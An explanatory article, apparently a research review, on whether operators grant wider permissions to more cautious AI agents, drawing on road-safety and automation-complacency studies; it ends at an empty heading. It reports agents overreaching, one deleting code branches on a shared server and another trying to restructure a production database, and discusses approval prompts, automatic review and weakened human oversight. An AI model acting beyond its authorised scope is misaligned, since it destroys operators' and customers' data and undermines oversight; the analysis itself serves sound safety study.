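# Risk compensation when operators give more cautious AI agents wider permissions

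## What is risk compensation, and how could it apply to AI agents?

Risk compensation, also called the Peltzman effect, happens when people take more risks because they believe something has become safer. Most research concerns drivers, who may offset the benefit of better brakes by driving faster. Something similar could happen with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a computer as well as write text.

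Suppose a firm uses an agent to look after its customer records. The agent works on a test copy of the database, and an engineer has to approve every command that changes data. The firm then starts using a new version of the agent. When an engineer tells it to clear out stale accounts, it finds recent orders on some of them, stops, and asks whether to go on. After watching it behave this way for a few weeks, the engineers decide that the approval step mostly wastes their time. They remove it and give the agent access to the live database that customers depend on.

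The new agent is less likely than the old one to delete something it shouldn't. But it also takes many more actions that nobody checks, and a bad deletion now destroys real records. The firm could end up safer, no safer, or worse off than before.

### Agents and their permissions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The operator is the person or firm that decides what the agent may do, whether a single user or a company administrator. The agent's permission scope is the data, accounts, commands and running time it can use without asking. To act outside that scope, the agent has to raise an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it.

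Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a graded set of these arrangements for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folders but stops for approval before most edits, system commands and network connections. In the next mode up, it can also edit, move and copy files without asking. In bypass mode, the most permissive, everything runs without a prompt except for a few actions, such as commands that would delete critical folders. Bypass mode is a form of auto-approve, meaning that actions go ahead with no approval prompt and no substitute check. In "auto mode", a second model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The general term for this is automatic review, so auto mode is not a form of auto-approve, despite its name.

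Operators can widen an agent's permission scope by giving it broader access, cutting approval steps, or letting it run longer unsupervised. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, includes an example of each. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, connected Claude Code to its sales, customer support and data systems for all 550 employees. The payroll software company Gusto got rid of repeated approval prompts. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m. These firms replaced the prompts with automatic review and kept some limits of their own. The stories also show how these changes tend to occur together. A firm that wants overnight runs has to cut approval steps too, because an agent that needs a human's approval at 2 a.m. will sit idle until morning.

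### From drivers to operators

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that compulsory safety equipment made accidents less harmful and that drivers responded by taking more risks. Those extra risks can offset some or all of the protection. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman estimated that they offset virtually all of it, though he says in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the size of the response is still disputed.

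Unlike a driver, who is in the car when it crashes, an operator who gives an agent too much access may lose little personally, while customers lose their records or see them leak. Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risk when somebody else bears the consequences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper on systems of several agents, applies risk compensation and moral hazard to software that can easily undo its mistakes. It argues that reliable undo may weaken the effort to avoid mistakes, and that the developer who gains from a shortcut is often not the one who has to clean up afterward. The argument is by analogy, without measurements, but it raises the possibility that operators might respond to better safeguards around the agent as well as to better judgment in the agent itself.

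### Counting the harm

Severe harm means large or irreversible loss, such as a deleted production database or leaked confidential data. Three quantities determine how much of it an operator should expect over some period:

expected severe harm = chance that an action goes severely wrong × exposure × loss when it does

The chance that something goes wrong depends largely on the agent's judgment. A common failure is overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the operator authorised or intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another tried to restructure a production database.

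Exposure is the number of consequential actions an agent takes without an effective check. If an engineer approves a command without reading it, the command still counts towards exposure, so removing that prompt adds less risk than it seems to. Automatic review by a second model lowers exposure to the extent that the model catches bad actions.

Fewer approval steps and longer runs mostly raise exposure. Broader access can also raise exposure, but its distinctive effect is to increase the possible loss, since the agent can damage more valuable things.

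In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent takes 10,000 unchecked consequential actions a month. One in 10,000 goes severely wrong and costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a month. A new version of the agent halves the failure rate to one in 20,000, which would cut the expected loss to $50,000 if permissions stayed the same. But the firm responds to the improvement by widening the agent's permissions. Unchecked actions rise by a factor of 1.6, to 16,000 a month, and the loss per failure rises by a factor of 1.25, to $125,000. The firm should now expect 0.8 failures a month at $125,000 each, so its expected loss is back to $100,000 (0.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 1).

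The offset is the share of the safety gain that risk compensation cancels. It equals the harm that the wider permissions add, divided by the harm that better judgment would have removed on its own. In the example, both are $50,000, so the offset is 100%, or full. In the table, the operator's response varies while the agent's improvement stays fixed, and every quantity is a multiple of its old value.

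| Operator's response | Chance | Exposure | Loss | Expected harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves permissions alone | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| Cuts approval steps only | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 60% (partial) |
| Also broadens access | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1 | 100% (full) |
| Broadens access further | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 140% (more than full) |

If wider permissions offset part of the safety gained from a more cautious agent, the firm is still safer than before, but by less than the improvement in the agent would suggest. If they offset more than all of the gain, the firm is less safe than it was with the previous agent.

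The formula gives only the average harm, which can stay the same while the pattern of failures changes. In the full-offset case, the firm has fewer failures but each one is bigger, which is bad for a firm that could not survive a big one. The formula also omits benefits. If the firm gets 60% more work out of its agent for the same expected harm, it may consider that worthwhile, and it may be right. Finally, the three quantities can change together. An agent with broader access encounters new situations, so the chance of a severe mistake may not stay at half its old value.

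### What looks like risk compensation but isn't

Whether wider permissions count as risk compensation depends on why the firm granted them. If a firm upgrades its agent in March and widens permissions in April, the timing alone does not establish risk compensation, because the firm may have had other reasons that would apply even if the new agent's judgment were no better than the old one's.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and people who approve that often may well prefer to turn the prompts off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests, even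 though the agent had not become more careful. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to read repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

Pressure can do the same. Another of their interviewees, with three hours left to deliver some work, had no intention of reading anything the agent produced. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and one complained that the AI created more work than it solved but that "we are very pressured to use it". That remark is about using agents at all, rather than about permissions, but it shows that pressure can lead people to use a tool they think poorly of. Firms also face pressure from competitors. If a rival's agents work through the night, a manager may feel obliged to allow the same, regardless of how the agents behave.

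Sometimes an agent's permissions widen without the operator deciding anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode. Users who had never changed the setting went from answering permission prompts themselves to having a second model answer them. The company justified the change with tests in which automatic review did at least as well as people clicking through prompts, so it was responding to evidence about the reviewer rather than to better judgment in the agent. A vendor could also loosen a default because its newest agent seemed more careful. That would be risk compensation by the vendor, and a study of operators' choices alone would miss it.

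The distinction matters because it changes the benefit of better judgment. If competitive pressure would have forced the firm in the example to widen its permissions anyway, expected harm would have doubled with the old agent (1 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2). With the new one, it stays level. The before-and-after figures are the same as in a full offset, but the more careful agent has halved the harm the firm would otherwise have faced, and risk compensation has not reduced that benefit. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know what the operator would have done with an agent that had not improved.

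An operator's reasons for widening an agent's permissions are hard to observe and can be mixed. An engineer who is tired of permission prompts, for example, may use the new model's caution as an excuse. Still, the explanations make somewhat different predictions. Fatigue should increase with the number of prompts, pressure should increase with deadlines, and the effect of a new default should appear on the day the vendor changes it. Risk compensation should depend on how safe operators believe the agent is, so they should narrow its permissions after it makes a mistake. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) provides some evidence for this, reporting a user study in which people were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. That finding doesn't show whether operators respond as readily to good behaviour.

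### The links in the claim

The claim that more careful agents could leave severe harm level or raise it needs four things to be true:

1. The agent's judgment improves, so that a given action is less likely to go severely wrong.
2. Operators notice.
3. They widen permissions for that reason.
4. The added exposure or loss cancels the gain or outweighs it.

If the first three links hold and the fourth fails, risk compensation still occurs, but it offsets only part of the safety gain. No study has yet followed the same operators through all four links, so the evidence comes from separate studies, and evidence for one link may not be relevant to the next.

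The first two can differ because operators respond to the safety they perceive. They mostly see the agent stop and ask. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, about 11% of those stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. An operator can easily observe such a stop but has no record of a disaster that didn't happen. The firm in the opening example saw that an agent was careful about deletions and inferred that it was careful in general. If the agent is no better than before at keeping confidential files private, the firm has widened its permissions because of an improvement much smaller than it imagines. It has also removed the enforced check because the agent asks voluntarily, so only the agent's own judgment now protects the live data from a bad command.

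*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 road-safety review by Hedlund, which concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings but not others, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. Many users of AI agents seem likely to compensate on all four counts. For example, a Claude Code user who wants to go faster can change permission mode mid-session with a keyboard shortcut, although an employee with the same motive has much less control if an administrator has locked the settings.

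Developers' answers offer some support for the third link. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability. But these answers only describe what developers say they would do. In actual use, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases in late 2025, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause of the growth.

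The same survey is relevant to the fourth link. In 59% of the answers, developers asked for agents whose actions they could limit, observe or undo. An operator who insists on such controls before widening permissions can reduce expected harm. If the firm in the worked example had set up backups that halved the loss per failure, its expected harm would have been 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original, lower than if it had left the permissions unchanged.

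## Does making things safer lead people to take more risks?

Making things safer often leads people to take more risks, but the extra risk usually cancels only part of the safety gain. Most of the evidence comes from roads and racetracks, with less research on helmets, vaccines and face masks, and none of these studies involves AI.

### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid-1960s, the US government began requiring safety equipment in new cars, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman asked whether the real death rate had fallen to match.

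Peltzman couldn't observe the same years without the rules, so he estimated them. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the road-safety literature, describes his method. He used US data from 1947 to 1972 to work out how the death rate before regulation had depended on alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a trend over time. He then projected that relationship into the years after regulation and compared the result with actual deaths. Total deaths were no lower than projected. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. A chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with the result he could put forward "most confidently", that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

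Peltzman explained this by treating the risk of death as the price of what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. Safety equipment lowers that risk, so drivers choose more intensity. The theory predicts that drivers will offset some of the safety gain but not how much, so his claim that they offset all of it depends entirely on the statistics.

Peltzman's statistics were weak. In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that he should have kept separate and had used poor proxies for some variables. For example, Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars whom reckless drivers supposedly endangered, but more motorcyclists will die if more people take up motorcycling, even if car drivers behave exactly as before. When Robertson adjusted the model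 for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the faulty measures, he found that regulation had reduced deaths and had no effect on pedestrians.

Crandall and Graham's 1984 study, which Vrolix also summarises, extended the data to 1981 and added more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some sign that the rules had led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. In an interview with Chicago Booth, Peltzman has since called his paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, but his finding of a full offset, the most famous result in the field, is poor evidence that a full offset is normal.

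### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk and keeps comparing it with the risk they feel. When something makes driving feel safer, people drive more dangerously until the felt risk returns to the target. Over the long run, a country's accident rate would then depend only on how much risk its people accept, and better cars or roads would make no lasting difference. If the same were true of operators, more cautious agents would not reduce harm unless operators also came to want less risk.

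The standard example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Vrolix recounts that deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, then returned to their old level within about a year. According to Wilde, the unfamiliar roads felt dangerous, so people took extra care until they got used to them. This illustrates well how people adjust to perceived risk, but it isn't much of a test of the strong claim. Changing sides didn't make the roads permanently safer, so there was no lasting safety gain for drivers to offset by taking more risks.

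Most researchers reject the strong claim, partly because it is hard to test. Wilde doesn't explain in detail how people set their target, or how anyone else could measure it. UTTRI's *Risk Compensation* (2018), a set of slides from the University of Toronto's transportation research institute, points out that this makes the theory circular, because if accidents stay level, the theory is right, and if they fall, the target must have changed. According to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the US rate of car deaths fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which left it at about 6% of the original rate. A defender of Wilde could reply that Americans came to want much less risk, but would need independent evidence that they did.

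When researchers have managed to test risk homeostasis theory, the results have tended to count against it. Evans and Graham found in a 1991 study that US seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, in line with engineers' expectations, and they rejected homeostasis on that basis. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor judged that Wilde's model had little empirical support and that findings on it sometimes flatly contradicted each other. Risk compensation requires only that people respond to how safe they feel, so one can accept it without accepting a fixed target level of risk.

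### Seat-belt laws

Seat belt laws offer a test because belts don't protect pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths rise after a belt law, drivers are probably taking less care.

Some early studies of seat belt laws found that it does. Britain made drivers wear belts from 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers then fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though they were cautious about the cause. Evans and Graham found a similar pattern in American states where police could enforce the belt law only after stopping a driver for something else. Deaths there rose by 8.7% among pedestrians, 14.3% among cyclists and 3.4% among motorcyclists.

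Even if these increases are accurate, they imply a small offset, because most people who die on the roads are in cars. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on US roads each year. An 8% fall in deaths among occupants would save 2,800 lives, and a 9% rise among everyone else would cause 450 more deaths. If the extra recklessness hurt only people outside cars, those deaths would offset about 16% of the lives saved.

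Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, doubted that there was even that much. They used data on belt use and road deaths from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state adopted a belt law during that period, but in different years, so they could compare states that had just passed a law with states that hadn't yet.

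Cohen and Einav also addressed a flaw in some of the earlier work. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together without one causing the other. Researchers who ignore this may conclude that belts make people reckless. Cohen and Einav instead looked at changes in belt use that the laws caused. They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and found no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

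Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 1,500 to 3,000 deaths a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Their test gives little support for risk compensation as the reason for the gap. Another possibility is that seat belt laws mainly get careful people to start wearing belts, and those people were already less likely to crash.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths among anyone else. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis linked a move to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars, so a small offset remains possible. The test would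 also miss reckless driving that hurt only the people in the driver's own car.

Wearing a seat belt can lead individual drivers to take more risks. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which people who habitually refused to wear belts put one on at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they did without it. But these people may be unusual drivers in other ways, and the experiment measured their driving, not their injuries. Even a strong response in a few people could have almost no effect on the number of road deaths nationally.

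Maheshri and Winston argue that much road-safety research can't detect risk compensation. Crash tests leave out the driver. Police accident reports contain only trips that ended in a crash, so they can't show whether a safety device led people to crash more or less often. State totals, which the belt-law studies use, avoid this problem but can answer fewer questions. Anyone studying AI agents from incident reports will face the same difficulty as with police reports, because incident reports leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

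### Racing drivers and better brakes

The strongest evidence for compensation comes from motor racing. NASCAR, the American stock-car series, has similar cars, skilled drivers, compulsory safety equipment and a record of every crash. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used the series to study how drivers reacted as their cars became safer. Their data covered races from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel told Insurance Journal (2007) that they could in effect watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather, which no study of ordinary traffic can do.

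Drivers did become more reckless and had more accidents, but total injuries fell because the extra recklessness wasn't enough to cancel the protection, as a summary on the racing site Jayski (2007) explains. The study therefore found a partial offset, though people often cite it as proof of the Peltzman effect.

Later racing studies vary in what they measure. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports that Andrew Maness's research on 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. A given rise in recklessness may cause a larger or smaller rise in harm, so this doesn't mean that 38% of the safety benefit was lost. Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) found more accidents on the track and greater risk to spectators and pit crews after one major safety rule. Because they studied a single rule, other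 changes in the sport around the same time could account for some of the increase. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is the closest of these findings to Peltzman's original result.

Racing drivers are an extreme case because a little more risk can win them the race, but a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s suggests that something similar can happen on city streets. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a fleet in which only some cars had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during an emergency stop. Cars with and without them had accidents at about the same rate. Observers who rode along as passengers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. This offset nearly all of the brakes'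 safety benefit, although the trial covered one fleet of professional drivers, who earn more by arriving sooner.

Drivers compensate much more for better brakes than for seat belts, possibly because they can feel better brakes every time they use them, whereas a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. Vrolix cites several studies that support this explanation. Lund and O'Neill proposed in 1986 that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Sagberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 1997 by comparing anti-lock brakes and airbags.

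The rule has exceptions. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2006 study they wrote with Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of anti-lock brakes and early airbags. In the Formula One study, drivers responded more strongly than ordinary motorists to changes in how deadly a crash would be, perhaps because they know their equipment better.

If the rule holds for agents, operators are likely to compensate more for better judgment than for better backups, though nobody has tested this prediction. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is like a car with better brakes, because it prevents accidents and its operator can see the difference in everyday use. Backups are more like airbags, because they limit the damage from a bad command but give the operator little feedback until something goes wrong.

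### Helmets, vaccines and masks

Outside motoring, the evidence for compensation is thinner. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) summarises the research on bicycle helmets, including a meta-analysis which found that helmets protect cyclists, with little evidence of harmful side effects. Studies of how people ride have mixed results. One found that helmets had no effect on speed, and another that men, but not women, rode faster with them. A third found that cyclists who said they always wore a helmet took risks more often than those who said they didn't, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

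Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*, had participants do a computer task while wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The researchers presented the helmet only as a mount. Participants who wore it scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, even though it couldn't protect them from anything in the task. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realising it. If so, the effect differs somewhat from the one Peltzman described, in which drivers take more risk in return for something they want. A computer task is also very different from a busy road, so the result may not apply there.

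Some people also feared that teenagers vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, would feel protected and take more sexual risks. Kasting and colleagues reviewed the research in *Tempest in a Teapot* (2016) and found no evidence that they did. In HIV prevention, *Give PrEP a chance* questions whether risk compensation is a useful idea at all, and distinguishes it from disinhibition, in which people stop restraining themselves because they no longer care about the danger. For example, a drunk person may pick a fight without believing that fighting has become safer. An operator worn down by approval fatigue may similarly stop caring about the danger.

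Research on face masks during the pandemic found effects in both directions. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* (2023) found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but not close enough to cancel the mask's protection. This is one of the few cases in which people respond to someone else's precaution, as an operator does when an agent becomes more careful.

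But one form of caution can also encourage another, at least when people choose it. COSSA (2023), a US consortium of social science associations, describes a study in which people who wore masks outdoors by choice also kept more distance than people without masks. In another example from the same article, delivery drivers who set themselves a goal of stopping fully at junctions also began to use their seat belts and turn signals more. Drivers at another store, whose managers had set the goal for them, met it but did not use their seat belts or turn signals more.

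The mask study also shows how comparisons between people can mislead, since those who volunteer to wear a mask are probably more careful to begin with. Comparisons between firms that use agents could mislead in the same way. If cautious firms choose the most careful agents and also keep their permissions narrow, a survey would find that careful agents tend to have narrow permissions, but it wouldn't show what those firms would do if their agents improved.

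### Hedlund's four conditions

These studies found anything from no measurable response to a nearly full offset of the safety benefit. The UTTRI slides conclude that people's adjustments generally reduce the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it, and the seat-belt and NASCAR results fit that. But an average over such different cases is a poor guide to any new one. The four conditions in Hedlund's 2000 review, which Vrolix explains in detail, are visibility, effect, motivation and control. Agents meet them to different degrees.

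Operators can easily see when an agent asks questions, but some improvements in its judgment are hard to notice. If a new version is better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in web pages, an operator who has never suffered such an attack won't notice in daily work. That operator has less reason to loosen permissions, unless the vendor advertises the improvement. Visible caution can also mislead operators by making them feel safer than they are. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety declines when people's feeling of safety grows faster than safety itself, as when a clearer view at a junction leads drivers to cross it too fast.

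Hedlund's condition of effect is that the safety measure changes how the task goes or how people feel about it. He counts discomfort among these feelings, such as a motorcyclist's dislike of a heavy helmet. A cautious agent can also cause discomfort, because each question it asks interrupts someone. It may make an operator feel both safer and more impatient, but only feeling safer leads to risk compensation.

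Motivation is probably the easiest condition for agents to meet. A driver who speeds may save a few minutes, while an operator who drops an approval step can save hours of an engineer's time and let the agent work through the night. Elvik, whose list of influences Vrolix gives alongside Hedlund's, adds that people who have already changed their behaviour because of a danger are likely to change it back once the danger shrinks. Drivers slow down on a narrow road and speed up again when engineers widen it. Many firms added approval prompts because they didn't trust their agents, so a more trustworthy agent removes the reason for them.

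Agents differ from cars most in how closely their use can be controlled. Drivers have a lot of freedom because the police can't watch every road, whereas software can enforce permissions on every action an agent takes. Locked settings can stop employees from compensating, but the administrator who can change those settings also sees that the agent has improved and wants more work out of it, and may face no such restriction. An administrator can also widen permissions for a whole company with one change, so their decision can have a wider effect than a single driver's.

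### Where operators differ from drivers

Judged by these conditions, operators seem more like taxi drivers with new brakes than motorists with new seat belts, although the comparison has limits.

Operators face more moral hazard than drivers do. Evidence on Peltzman's pedestrians and NASCAR's pit crews suggests that compensation can shift harm onto bystanders even when the person in charge is also at risk. With agents, bystanders may bear most of the loss, which removes much of the fear that restrains drivers. Financial consequences can replace some of that fear. When the Munich taxi company began to charge drivers for part of the repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records, accidents fell. A firm whose customers would sue or leave after a leak has a similar reason to be careful, but the employee who approves the access may never have to pay.

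Drivers and operators also make their choices differently. Drivers adjust their speed from moment to moment, largely by habit, and a near miss can slow them down immediately. Operators do some things by habit, such as approving prompts without reading them, but they usually change permission settings deliberately. That could mean less compensation, because somebody has to decide on the change and a colleague may object. Once changed, though, the setting stays in force. An agent with broad access keeps it for every later task, including ones its operator never considered, whereas a driver who feels too safe on a straight road still slows down for the next bend. If nobody is watching the agent, the operator may also have no near misses to learn from.

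Many operators are firms, and unlike a driver, a firm has its knowledge of risk spread among people who may not talk to each other. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that organisations systematically underestimate risk. The causes it lists include pressure to deliver and a readiness to accept a manufacturer's word that a component rarely fails. Its argument isn't about risk compensation, and a firm can underestimate the risk of an agent that hasn't improved. But if managers learn that a new agent makes half as many mistakes, and never hear from the engineers who know where it still fails, they may widen its permissions further than any of those engineers would have.

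A self-driving car may be a better comparison than brakes or seat belts. Maheshri and Winston note that its passenger no longer decides how to drive but still decides where and when to travel, and that these choices aren't random. If people trust the car more than they trusted themselves, they might set out in a snowstorm when they would once have stayed home. Similarly, an operator leaves each action to the agent but decides which systems it can enter and how long it can run.

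## What happens to human supervision as automation becomes more reliable?

When automation rarely fails, the people supervising it tend to watch it less closely, and they are often slower to step in when it does fail. An operator can therefore lose part of a safety gain without changing any permissions. Suppose the firm that uses an agent on its customer records keeps its approval step. After three months of sensible commands, the engineer reads only the first few words of each one before approving it. The agent's permissions haven't changed, but its exposure has gone up because the engineer's approval is no longer an effective check.

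Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described this problem decades before people supervised AI agents. Their evidence comes mostly from industrial plants, simulated cockpits and cars.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process makes people's two remaining jobs harder. They have to check that the automatic system is working, and take over when it isn't.

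People find it hard to monitor an automated system when little happens. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and people are bad at checking equipment that has worked well for a long time.

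An agent that stops and asks before risky actions is a bit like an alarm. The engineer doesn't need to watch it constantly, but may come to assume that nothing is wrong as long as the agent doesn't ask. If the agent then fails to recognise a dangerous command, it won't ask, and the engineer will get no warning.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because people lose skills they don't use. They usually have to step in after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than they did in normal operation. They also need to know in detail what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that time, and neither does an engineer who has to repair a live database after an agent has spent six hours changing it.

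Bainbridge also objected that firms automate a decision because a computer makes it better than a person can, and then ask a person to check it. That person can't redo the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

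The paper is mainly an argument, and one of its examples counts against it. At one automated plant, operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. People don't always grow to trust a machine, and some would rather do the work themselves than watch the machine do it.

### Experiments on missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation could make people worse at catching its failures. In the study, 40 people ran a simulated flight for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. In one condition, the routine's reliability stayed either low or high throughout, and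 in the other it switched between the two every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability had stayed constant. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that they could still monitor the routine but had shifted their attention to steering and fuel, where it seemed more useful.

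Some of the constant routines had consistently low reliability, so the experiment shows the effect of consistent reliability more than of high reliability. Later experiments with simulated aircraft displays tested high reliability more directly. Participants monitored the automation poorly when it was about as reliable as real systems, and they got worse as they gained experience with it.

A drop in attention counts as risk compensation if an engineer decides that the new agent is safe enough to skim its commands. Exposure also rises if the engineer's mind wanders because nothing ever happens, but that isn't risk compensation, since the engineer needn't believe that anything has become safer.

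Other research has varied how much the automation does, rather than how reliably it does it. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments and ranked the systems in each by their degree of automation, which could range from only sorting information for a person to choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of 0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the job themselves (−0.34). People using more automated systems also had a poorer grasp of what was going on.

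These problems were most likely when automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. AI agents already choose actions, even in Claude Code's manual mode, where the agent proposes each command and the person only approves it.

The meta-analysis doesn't show that more automation causes more harm overall. If people handle breakdowns twice as badly but face a tenth as many, they are better off. Results also varied between experiments, and in some, people handled breakdowns no worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use data like these to predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

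*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system know less about what is happening, and are less likely to be able to take over, as the system becomes more autonomous and more reliable. Endsley's *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018) gives several reasons. People who trust a system check it less, they may get different information from it than they would if they were in control, and watching takes less active thought than doing. They therefore notice problems late and need longer to work out what the system has been doing.

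### Drivers with less to do

Figures in Endsley's slides show how little practice supervisors can get at taking over as automation becomes more reliable. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, in which the automation switched off and a person took over. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz's test cars averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements and Waymo's averaged 5,596. At those rates, a Mercedes test driver would have taken over about 2,700 times in 12,000 miles and a Waymo driver about twice. Waymo's system was much better on this measure, but its drivers had little reason to expect trouble on any given day.

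Most drivers with automation have only partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while they are supposed to keep watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on these drivers as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but other findings conflict with this. Findings also conflict on whether the driver's mental workload differs from that in manual driving.

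One reason for the disagreement may be that drivers differ in what they do with their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compared adaptive cruise control, which only manages a car's speed, with systems that do nearly all the driving. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to attend to the road, while those in highly automated cars can turn to something else. With either kind of automation, drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the traffic situation than manual drivers were. Attention also suffered in the flight simulator when people had something else to do.

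That is a problem for supervising AI agents, because people usually use them to free up time for other work. An engineer who watched every step would save little time. But comparing driving with the automation on and off doesn't show whether attention keeps falling over months of trouble-free use, which would be closer to how an engineer gets used to an agent.

### Analysts who followed the agent's lead

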